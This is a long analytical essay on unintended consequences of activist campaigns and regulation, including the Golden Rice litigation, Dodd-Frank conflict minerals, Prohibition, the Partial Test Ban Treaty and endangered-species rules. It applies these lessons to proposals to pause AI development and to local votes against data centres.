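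Potrykus and other supporters reply that regulation made such problems much worse. Regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately, and each needs its own expensive safety data. Developers therefore had to choose an insertion before they had seen much of how it performed in the field. When it turned out badly, they had to start again with another. If campaigners made those rules stricter, they share some blame for the lost years. How much is unclear, since many governments would have wanted safety data on a new kind of food anyway. Until about 2017, poorly performing plants probably caused more of the delay than protest did.

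### The Philippine court case

The later delay is easier to attribute to campaigners. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations, joined Greenpeace and others in asking a court for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy that protects the right to a healthy environment.

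On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals granted the Writ of Kalikasan against Golden Rice. The ruling revoked the crop's permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reported that the ruling also stopped work on an insect-resistant GM eggplant. The judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment. No crop, including conventional ones, could meet that standard if a court applied it literally.

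PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case, the ban remained in force, and government projects to support the two crops had stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court had halted field testing of GM crops once before, in December 2015, but reversed that decision the following August, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016).

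Without the lawsuit, farmers would almost certainly have kept growing the rice. *Potential health benefits of Golden Rice* (Zimmermann and Qaim, 2004) valued the gain for the Philippines at $16 million to $88 million a year once farmers had adopted it. But vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008 without any Golden Rice, and farmers had barely begun to plant it when the court intervened. The annual loss so far is therefore probably below $16 million.

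High-dose vitamin A capsules are the main alternative to Golden Rice, though a country could use both. The capsules are cheap and, according to the UNICEF figures in The Argument, cut deaths among children by 12% to 24%. But they have to reach each child every few months, whereas a family that grows Golden Rice can save its own seed.

Filipino regulators have since approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. They cleared it for planting in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) from ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend this approval too. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reported the network's argument that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling wages, and that the solution is to address those causes. MASIPAG may be right about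 the causes, but raising wages takes a long time and doesn't conflict with planting better rice in the meantime.

### Zambia turns down food aid

Drought and poor harvests left nearly three million Zambians short of food in 2002. The United States offered maize, some of it GM. Several neighbouring countries accepted GM maize if it was milled first, so that farmers couldn't plant it. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused it even as flour and called it poison. Hungry villagers broke into at least one store of the maize before aid workers could take it away.

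The government sent scientists abroad to investigate, and they advised keeping the ban. They worried about the health of people who eat maize at almost every meal, and about losing exports to Europe if GM plants spread into local fields. European campaigners had encouraged the fear about health, and the European moratorium made the fear about exports reasonable. Zambian farm and church groups also opposed the maize, and the president made the decision.

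Nobody has produced a credible count of deaths caused by Zambia's refusal, though writers who cite it often imply that thousands starved. The World Food Programme found other grain, but it arrived late and fell short of what people needed for part of the winter. The next harvest was about twice as large, and the famine aid officials had feared did not happen. Some people probably went hungrier for longer, and some may have died. The decision was still reckless, because Mwanawasa couldn't have known that enough replacement food would come.

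### Did campaigners help the big seed companies?

Many opponents of GM crops feared that a few companies would own the world's seed. A MASIPAG officer told Davao Today that corporate GM crops would replace traditional seeds and trap small farmers in debt. Costly rules may have made concentrated ownership more likely, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) reports that EU approval often costs several tens of millions of euros, and says this effectively leaves the market to large multinationals. The paper doesn't test the second claim, but the arithmetic points that way. A 2011 survey for the industry body CropLife International put the regulatory cost of a new GM trait at about $35 million. If the seller earned $10 per hectare from the trait, it would need 3.5 million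 hectares to recover that cost, which is a tenth of one year's American maize crop. Philippine farmers grow about 21,000 hectares of eggplant, so at the same cost and margin an eggplant trait would need more than 160 years.

But that survey put the total cost of a new trait at $136 million, so regulation made up only about a quarter, and the other costs also favour large companies. The theory also fits the timing poorly, because Monsanto spent billions of dollars buying American seed companies between 1996 and 1998, before the moratorium and in a country with fairly permissive rules. Patents were a strong reason to merge, because a company with a patented gene needs good seed varieties to put it in. Europe has some of the toughest rules, yet it has kept many medium-sized breeders, partly because they never had to compete with GM seed.

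Argentina offers a better test because it exempts many gene-edited crops, which often contain no DNA from other species, from its GM rules. In *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics*, Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020) found that small companies and public institutes developed far more of these crops than of the older GM ones, where multinationals dominated. Gene editing is also cheaper, so lighter rules don't explain the whole difference.

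The effect is clearest in the Philippines, where the court stopped both Golden Rice, which came from a public institute, and insect-resistant eggplant, which came from a state university. Farmers there meanwhile planted 741,000 hectares of GM maize, according to Manila Bulletin, much of it from multinational seed companies. Approval costs probably kept small developers and minor crops out of the market, although they were not the main cause of the mergers. In that respect, the campaign partly backfired for those who objected mainly to corporate control.

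### Europe's new rules

The EU has now loosened some of its rules. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under its 2001 GM law, even when they contained no foreign DNA. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a separate regulation for plants made with "new genomic techniques". These techniques either make targeted changes to a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could naturally breed with.

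The regulation has two categories, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. These plants need only a simple check, though organic farmers still may not use them. Category 2 covers everything else, which stays under the GM rules with some changes. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide can't enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Most of the original GM crops had these traits.

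The European Commission states that the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028 and that gene-edited plants remain under the old law until then. Companies can still patent the plants, so the argument about who controls seed will continue. *Review 606*, from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, concedes that the industry has won on the new techniques but points out that it hasn't managed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops, which have now lasted more than 25 years.

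### A model for pausing AI?

The campaign against GM crops stopped a profitable technology within three years, so it interests people who want to stop another. In 2023 Charlie Harrison studied the GM protests to see whether similar ones could bring about a US-led pause in AI development within about five years. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours on research into protest movements in general. Harrison was more confident in the history than in the lessons for AI.

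GM crops seemed a closer match to AI than nuclear power did, because no disaster like Chernobyl had turned people against them. Harrison found several reasons for optimism. Polls showed that many Americans were already worried about AI and that most would support some kind of pause. The GM campaign had succeeded even though Harrison could find no march of tens of thousands. It had also beaten an industry that probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies did in 2023. Still, Harrison concluded that a pause would be hard to win soon, because AI protesters had almost no allies in government, unlike the GM protesters.

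That has begun to change, at least in Britain, where ControlAI has won over some lawmakers. But those lawmakers have much less power than Green ministers with a vote in the Council.

GM crops and AI differ in ways that weaken the comparison, and Harrison raised several of them. A supermarket could replace GM soya within months without customers noticing, but people who use AI every day would miss it. AI companies were losing money in pursuit of later gains, so a boycott would have hurt them less. Each European government could restrict GM crops without waiting for a treaty, and none thought a rival's GM maize threatened its security.

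The two campaigns differ most in what they need to succeed. Opponents of GM food could keep it out of European fields and shops while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of it. If advanced AI is as dangerous as its opponents believe, keeping it out of one region protects nobody there. Harrison answered that the United States controls enough of the supply of advanced chips to impose a temporary halt by itself. That might work for a while, but the US government would have to do far more than the GM campaign ever asked five governments to do.

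Harrison also agrees that Europe over-regulated GM crops, but thinks the fears about AI are better founded. The GM campaign's success is not evidence for or against that view, because much of the campaign's early momentum came from mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

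## What happens when a banned or boycotted activity moves elsewhere?

A law or boycott can stop a particular supplier, but it rarely stops people from wanting what that supplier sold. Coal plants replaced much of Germany's lost nuclear power because people still wanted electricity. People can likewise turn to other sources of drinks, metals and jobs.

Displacement usually begins when campaigners cut off the best-known suppliers, who are the easiest to reach. Demand persists, so others can make money by meeting it. These newcomers often have no brand to protect or already work outside the law, so campaigners have little hold over them. An unregistered workshop, for example, has no reason to worry about bad publicity the way a clothing chain does.

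Some of the activity normally does stop, however, so the result depends on how much of it moves and how much worse it becomes.

### Drinking under Prohibition

From January 1920 until December 1933, the United States banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. Nobody kept sales figures for the illegal trade, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel) estimates drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years. It barely changed when Prohibition ended, then returned to roughly its old level over the following decade.

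When drinking was at 30% of its earlier level, illegal alcohol would have had to do more than three times as much harm per drink as legal alcohol to cancel the benefit of people drinking less. When drinking was at 65% of that level, about one and a half times as much harm per drink would have been enough.

Illegal alcohol during Prohibition was certainly more dangerous than legal alcohol had been. Smugglers preferred spirits to beer, because a crate of whiskey is easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in barrels of beer. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirit prices by only 270%, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes prohibitions. The government required manufacturers to poison industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it, but bootleggers stole it and often failed to remove the poison. A common estimate is that this killed at least 10,000 people, but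 nobody made a reliable count. In 1930 an additive in Jamaica ginger, a medicine that many people bought for its alcohol, paralysed tens of thousands. The makers had used the additive to get it past government tests.

The evidence on violence is less clear. The recorded murder rate rose from about 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to nearly 10 in 1933, and fell after repeal. But some of the rise occurred because several states with high murder rates joined the national statistics during those years. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that Prohibition can't have created organised crime, since organised crime outlived it. This argument is weak because gangs that grew rich on liquor could move into other businesses.

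Researchers also disagree about how much of the fall in drinking was due to Prohibition. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that Prohibition may even have increased drinking. One possible reason is that bootleggers kept their costs down by paying no taxes and ignoring regulations. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that state bans had little effect on deaths from liver disease, and that some of the national decline came before 1920. However, Skeptic points out that Americans continued to drink less long after repeal. Prohibition may have changed their habits, although the Depression had also left them with less money for alcohol.

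Prohibition probably reduced drinking, especially in its first years. It is uncertain whether this saved more people than poisoned liquor and gang violence killed, and the balance almost certainly worsened as the illegal trade grew.

### Conflict minerals in eastern Congo

In 2010 armed men controlled or regularly visited about half of the small mines in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mostly to tax the miners. Western advocacy groups lobbied the US Congress to cut off this income. Congress responded with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking reform law passed in July 2010, which required companies listed on American stock markets to find out and disclose whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours. The campaign's influence is clearer than in most cases because Congress had little other reason to address Congolese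 mines in a banking law.

The law allowed companies to buy Congolese minerals, but tracing them was expensive, and companies feared bad publicity if they got it wrong. Congo supplied about 15% of the world's tantalum and very little of its tin, tungsten or gold. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) describes how many companies bought elsewhere. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Shortly afterwards, big electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their metal had not funded the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin stopped buying there.

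*Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) reports that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76%. It attributes about a quarter of this fall to trade that moved through "legal havens", places whose secrecy laws make it hard to tell who is trading what. The havens then sold more of these metals to countries where American companies had many suppliers. Prices at the mines dropped by about 16%, so traders willing to hide a shipment's origin could buy it for less. Chinese companies also kept buying, at a steep discount.

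Small-scale miners, who dig with hand tools, suffered much of the harm. Seay (2012) wrote in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* that the law had put between tens of thousands and 2 million of them out of work. The upper figure can't be right if a 2007 estimate of 710,000 to 860,000 small-scale miners in the eastern provinces was roughly correct. Even so, many families lost their main income.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied infant deaths among those families, using a survey in which mothers recalled the births and deaths of their children. The study covered children born from 2007 to 2012. It defined affected villages as those within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine, inside the zone that the American law and the Congolese ban targeted. It compared changes in infant deaths there with changes in villages near 3T mines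 outside the zone, and in villages inside the zone but far from such mines.

By one estimate, the law raised deaths in the first year of life in the affected villages from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, or about one extra death for every twelve babies born. The same analysis showed no increase near gold mines, which the boycott had hardly touched. Mothers in the affected villages were also less likely to have things like mosquito nets, so lost income is a plausible cause.

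The exact size of the effect is doubtful. The survey covered only 201 villages in the east, and only some of them were near the targeted mines. Infant deaths also fell near 3T mines outside the zone, and the method assumes that the affected villages would otherwise have improved as much. Parker and colleagues attribute the improvement to rising world prices. But exports from Katanga, a province mostly outside the zone, rose as exports from inside it fell. If buyers switched provinces, some babies in Katanga benefited from the boycott, and the net harm was smaller than the estimate suggests.

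By the same study's estimates, offsetting these deaths would have taken 116 fewer armed clashes around a village during a baby's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived where there were enough clashes for such a reduction to be possible.

### Did the fighting move too?

Fighting does not appear to have fallen. In the first detailed study, Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found more looting and more battles over gold. They argued that an armed group living off a mine has reason to keep the miners safe and working. Once 3T minerals lost their buyers, groups could rob civilians or fight for a gold mine instead. Gold is easy to smuggle, and most Congolese gold went to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the law didn't reach.

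Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and with three more years of data. In an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, the law raised the monthly chance of a battle by 44%, from roughly 13% to 18%. Looting became 51% more likely and violence against civilians 28% more likely. Affected territories without gold mines had no significant increase in any of these.

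Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, found a more favourable result. They argued that the law could only work once companies had learned to trace their minerals, so they looked for effects after 2014, the year of the first compulsory reports. Across Africa, conflict in mining regions of the countries the law covered fell by about 35% relative to other regions. Within eastern Congo, conflict fell where 3T mines were common, and there was weak evidence that it rose where gold mines were common.

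The most recent analysis, *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), follows eastern Congo until 2022 and finds no overall reduction in violence. In affected areas with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely.

| Study | Years of data | Start of the law's effect | Areas with 3T mines | Areas with gold mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
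| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | Weak evidence of less looting | More battles, looting and violence against civilians |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After 2014 | Less conflict | Weak evidence of more conflict |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | No clear effect | More violence |

Rockmore and colleagues raise the strong objection that the 2024 study has almost no data from before the law passed. Companies and armed groups reacted in 2010, so a comparison that begins that year can't show whether the law made things better or worse than before. Both results could be right, since violence might have risen in 2010 and then eased as companies started buying certified minerals again.

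The 2026 paper's text and table contradict each other in a check that sorts territories by their number of 3T mines. The text reports more violence in the territories with the fewest and the most mines, but the table's coefficients for those groups are negative, indicating less violence. The effect on violence in 3T areas therefore remains unclear, although all these studies find effects in the same direction for gold. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by GAO, the agency that audits American government programmes, also found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. This is weak confirmation because one of the 2026 paper's co-authors had worked at GAO.

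Supporters of the law say that critics focus too much on its first years. *Exaggerating unintended effects?* (Koch and Kinsbergen, 2018) argues that accounts of the harm overstated how long the boycott lasted and how much it covered. The Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law, reported that inspectors had approved 495 mines as conflict-free by December 2017. That number is equal to less than a fifth of the roughly 2,800 mines that researchers have mapped in the east, but it shows that the trade partly recovered. The Enough Project also pointed to Eric Kajemba, a Congolese civil society leader who signed a letter criticising the law in 2014 but later opposed suspending it.

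The law did give campaigners new leverage by revealing more of the facilities that smelt or refine these metals. The public knew of about 180 before the law, and company reports identified more than 1,000, according to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin. Smelters are the best place to check for conflict minerals, because nobody can tell where a metal came from once it has melted. If officials had built a system for identifying and checking smelters before companies left, miners might have kept more of their buyers.

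### Garment workers in Bangladesh

In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban American imports of goods made by children under 15. Congress hadn't passed it by 1996, but the threat frightened clothing manufacturers in Bangladesh, who sold about 60% of their output to the United States. They dismissed their child workers, most of them girls. Estimates of how many lost their jobs go up to about 50,000.

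Unusually, aid organisations then traced some of the children. Some had gone to unsafe workshops that paid less, or into prostitution, according to *The State of the World's Children 1997*, the annual report of the UN children's agency UNICEF (Bellamy, 1997). ShahidulNews reports that UNICEF and the International Labour Organization (ILO) made follow-up visits and found dismissed children crushing stones and hustling on the streets. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan who had supported her grandmother on her factory wage, said of the foreign buyers, "They loathe us, don't they?"

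Neither account gives the share of children who ended up in each kind of work. The evidence doesn't support the suggestion, common in retellings, that most of them became prostitutes. Some may have found tolerable jobs or gone back to school. Still, losing a factory job was a serious loss. A 14-year-old helper whom Bellamy describes earned 400 taka a month, or about $8, while the mother of another working child earned 100 taka as a domestic servant.

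Campaigners had influence over garment factories, but not stone-crushing yards, because the factories depended on American customers. Fewer than 5% of the world's child workers were in export industries, and a 1995 study of Bangladeshi cities found children doing more than 300 kinds of work outside those industries. It should have been easy to predict that dismissed children would move into this other work.

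Bellamy called the episode "a classic case of good motives gone wrong", but the pressure also led to a remedy. After an American coalition called for a boycott, the manufacturers' association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO in 1995. Factories would stop hiring children under 14 but keep those they already employed until they had school places. Families received about 300 taka a month to replace part of the lost wage. Roughly 10,000 children entered the programme, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The same organisations signed a further agreement in 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

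The agreement came too late for most of the dismissed children. If about 50,000 had lost their jobs, the programme reached at most a fifth of that number. But unlike the threat of a ban, it dealt with the reason children had been working.

### Would a pause in one country move AI development elsewhere?

Opponents of a pause in AI development often predict the same pattern. Suppose that the United States, acting alone, stopped companies from training more powerful models. The argument has five premises:

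1. People, companies and governments would still want more capable AI.
2. Researchers, chips and investment can move abroad. Engineers who lost their jobs in San Francisco could take what they knew to foreign companies, which could also buy the chips that American companies no longer needed.
3. With this help, foreign developers would soon build the systems that the pause was meant to prevent.
4. Those developers would be less careful than the American ones.
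5. American officials and campaigners would have less influence over them.

If all five are true, the pause makes the world less safe. The first is hard to dispute, and the last is probably true of any country that isn't a close American ally. The other three are more doubtful.

Chips are much harder to replace than whiskey, which almost anyone can make. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines needed to manufacture them. If the United States paused AI development but kept its limits on chip exports, China could not simply buy the chips that American companies had given up.

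China's own supply of computing power for AI is limited. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that China couldn't quickly take over the work of the largest American developers.

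Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

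Despite the shortage of chips, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best public American ones. Chinese developers have found ways to get more out of limited computing power, and some have trained their models on the answers of American ones. A halt in the United States would take away that help, so it would probably slow China too, though no one knows by how much.

AI is also easier to control than mining or liquor because it has so few leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and they depend on data centres too large to hide. But if even one of these companies moved to a friendly country that had not paused, much of the world's most advanced work would go with it. An American pause would therefore have to cover American companies' work abroad, and probably anyone else's use of American chips.

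Whether foreign developers would be less careful is mostly guesswork. Since 2023 China has required companies to assess chatbots before offering them to the public, mainly to control political content. Passing those checks is little evidence that a company could keep control of a much more capable system. A developer in Britain or Japan might be as careful as an American one.

How much displacement matters also depends on the harm. For harms like AI-assisted fraud, which grow with the amount of AI in use, it makes sense to weigh how much of the activity is replaced against how much worse the replacement is, as with illegal alcohol. This makes much less sense for a disaster that a single advanced system could cause. In that case, a pause gains only the time until the next developer builds such a system, and its value depends on what people do with that time.

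Most advocates answer that they aren't asking for a one-country pause. PauseAI US and ControlAI, for example, want worldwide limits. If every country able to build such systems joined an agreement and kept to it, the work would have nowhere to go.

This is a good reply to the claim that advocates want something foolish, but campaigns often win only part of what they ask for. The groups behind Section 1502 wanted a clean trade in minerals and at first got a boycott. Bangladeshi manufacturers dismissed children because of a bill that had not become law. An AI risk campaign could likewise win a national pause but no treaty. Some advocates would still welcome that, because a country that has paused can more credibly ask others to do the same. Others might reasonably think it worse than no pause.

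### The votes against data centres

Local restrictions are even easier to avoid than national ones. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

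Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists these voters' concerns as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Few of the voters were trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. If a company builds somewhere else, a town that voted no has largely got what it wanted, although another town may now have the same problems. Someone worried about superintelligence would consider the data centre just as dangerous in its new location.

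A month after the votes, it is too early to know where the rejected projects will go. Most companies will probably look first for another American site with enough power and a more welcoming council. If so many places refuse that suitable sites run short, the votes could slow AI development, and even a year's delay matters in an industry moving this fast. But a shortage would give companies more reason to build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where American regulators would have less control over how the chips are used.

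## Can a law won by campaigners protect what it was meant to curb?

A town that votes against a data centre keeps the building out of the town, but some laws fail to stop an activity even in the place they cover. A law can satisfy the public before it has solved the problem, or give people a reason to do what it restricts before it applies to them. It can also outlast the conditions that inspired it and become useful to people with other aims.

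### The treaty that sent nuclear tests underground

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and winds spread radioactive fallout around the world. By 1959 strontium-90, which collects in bones, had appeared in American wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) as the most important group campaigning against the tests. One of its advertisements showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Researchers in Missouri added to the pressure by analysing 300,000 baby teeth, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed*.

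On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaign was only one cause. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the year before, and President Kennedy had supported a ban since 1956, partly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Underground tests stayed legal because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

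These totals come from the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which include the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan:

| Countries | Above ground or under water, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Above ground or under water, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 457 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |
| France, China | 4 | 5 | 69 | 177 |

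The three original parties averaged about 66 explosions a year from 1957 to 1963, despite a halt of almost three years, but only about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. They still set off about twice as many in total after 1963 as before, over a longer period. Testing remained frequent enough for both superpowers to develop new warheads. To win over the military and doubtful senators, Kennedy had promised a vigorous programme of underground tests.

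The movement shrank almost at once. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but the one in the spring of 1964 drew 25, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

The treaty wasn't the only reason the movement declined. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* points out that activists were exhausted, relations with the Soviet Union were improving, and the Vietnam War gave people something else to protest against. But the student group collapsed a year before American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, so the war can't explain the start of the decline. SANE had recruited many people through fear of contaminated milk, and the treaty removed that fear even though the weapons remained.

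The treaty still did enough good that it would be wrong to call it a backfire. Fallout near the American test sites fell towards natural levels, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty also helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. If campaigners had insisted on a complete ban, they would probably have got nothing in 1963, because the dispute over inspections was real and two-thirds of the Senate had to approve any deal. But the partial ban made their campaign lose momentum. A treaty against all tests didn't open for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force, though only North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 1998.

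### Felling the trees before the woodpecker arrives

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill an endangered animal or damage the habitat it lives in, but exempts suitable land where the animal doesn't yet live. This gave owners of pine forest in North Carolina a reason to fell their trees before red-cockaded woodpeckers, which nest in old pines, moved in. Guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and keeping 200 acres of mature pine for one colony could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. A home builders' guide called felling the trees before the birds arrived the "scorched earth" technique.

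Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, used government data on 1,199 forest plots, surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990, to find out how often owners did this. They counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot and tested whether owners with more woodpeckers nearby were more likely to cut down their trees, after accounting for the age, type and value of the timber, how productive the land was, and whether a timber company controlled it.

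A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being felled over the six years. The chance was 50.9% for a stand with 171 colonies within 15 miles, the average for the area where the birds were most common. The difference was similar for younger and older stands. Owners in that area also felled their trees about three years earlier on average than owners where the birds were rare. The most likely explanation for this average is that most owners changed nothing and a few felled decades early. One landowner, Ben Cone, lowered the age at which he felled his trees from 80 years to 40.

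Lueck and Michael estimated that early felling destroyed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. That is a large loss, because in the early 1980s the bird had only 84 colonies on private land in its main North Carolina refuge. The low estimate comes from the five-mile count, whose effect was not statistically significant. The effects of the other two counts were significant, but only by a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. The basic finding is probably right, since Zhang also found in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* that owners near the birds were more inclined to cut.

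The law may still have helped the woodpecker overall. The Act also stopped owners who already had birds from felling their trees, and the study couldn't measure how much forest that saved. Most colonies were on public land, where no private owner stood to lose valuable timber. In 2024 the government moved the species from "endangered" to the less serious category of "threatened" because its numbers had grown.

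The government also found a partial remedy. From 1995, its Safe Harbor programme promised owners that if they protected the birds they already had, they would face no further restrictions when more arrived. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early felling in the 1990s. But in 2006, when officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat, the residents began cutting down mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

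Rules on other kinds of land have had the same effect. After North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months in 1999.

### Environmental review against clean energy and housing

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, after years of campaigning and a large oil spill off California. The law requires federal agencies to study a major project's likely environmental effects before approving it. Agencies don't have to choose the least harmful option, but opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, won a ruling that made the law much easier to enforce.

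At the time, environmentalists worried mostly about dams, motorways and power stations, so delay usually helped them. Today solar farms, wind farms and power lines need the same approvals. From 2010 to 2018, a full environmental impact statement took four and a half years on average. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed one in those years. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and 38% of the wind projects, compared with half of the pipelines. The solar figure overstates how often solar farms face lawsuits, because most are on private land and never need a full statement.

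The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster approvals, counted 387 cases under the law that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Non-profit groups brought 72% of them, and ten organisations brought 35%. Government agencies won about 80% of the time, but on average the final ruling came 4.2 years after the approval. An investor who must wait that long may give up even if the project is sure to win in court. But some projects go ahead while the case continues, so not all of that time is delay.

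Conservation Congress is in effect one activist in Montana, yet it sued the US Forest Service 24 times between 2010 and 2024. Many such suits challenge plans to thin or burn undergrowth to reduce wildfire damage in California. The activist believes these plans are a cover for logging. Nobody knows how much more forest burned because of the lawsuits.

California has its own review law, which also covers private building that needs a local permit. Jennifer Hernandez, a lawyer who represents developers, found that suits filed in 2020 challenged plans for about 48,000 homes, roughly half the number built in the state in a year. A study for the Rose Foundation, an environmental charity, found that fewer than 1% of projects subject to the law went to court. Both figures can be right because opponents mostly sue over large projects. The threat of a suit also affects projects that never reach court,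 and unions have used that threat to win agreements on pay and hiring.

In 2023 a California appeals court blocked student housing in Berkeley, partly because the university hadn't studied the noise students might make. The legislature changed the law within months, and in 2025 it exempted most new housing in built-up areas from environmental review. Congress set deadlines for federal environmental reviews in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies that conduct them. Environmental review has also stopped or improved many damaging projects, and nobody has a reliable total of its benefits or harms. But these corrections took about fifty years, and for much of that time environmental groups defended the laws against almost any change.

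### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies sometimes want the same rule as the people campaigning against them. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. The two groups could support these laws without ever meeting. Baptists publicly backed them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers gave the politicians money because the laws shut every legal bar one day a week.

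The bootleggers matter most when lawmakers write the details. In the 1970s, environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air. Power companies could have achieved much of that by switching to low-sulphur coal from the western states, but this would have hurt mines in the east. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that new coal plants, whatever coal they burned, in effect had to install expensive scrubbers to remove sulphur from the smoke. Environmentalists and eastern coal interests both supported the change. Because it made new plants more expensive and exempted existing ones, companies had a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

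In 2021 voters in Maine rejected a power line that would bring Canadian hydropower to New England. Conservation groups opposed the line because it would cut through forest, and owners of gas and nuclear plants paid for much of the campaign against it. A jury later allowed construction to resume.

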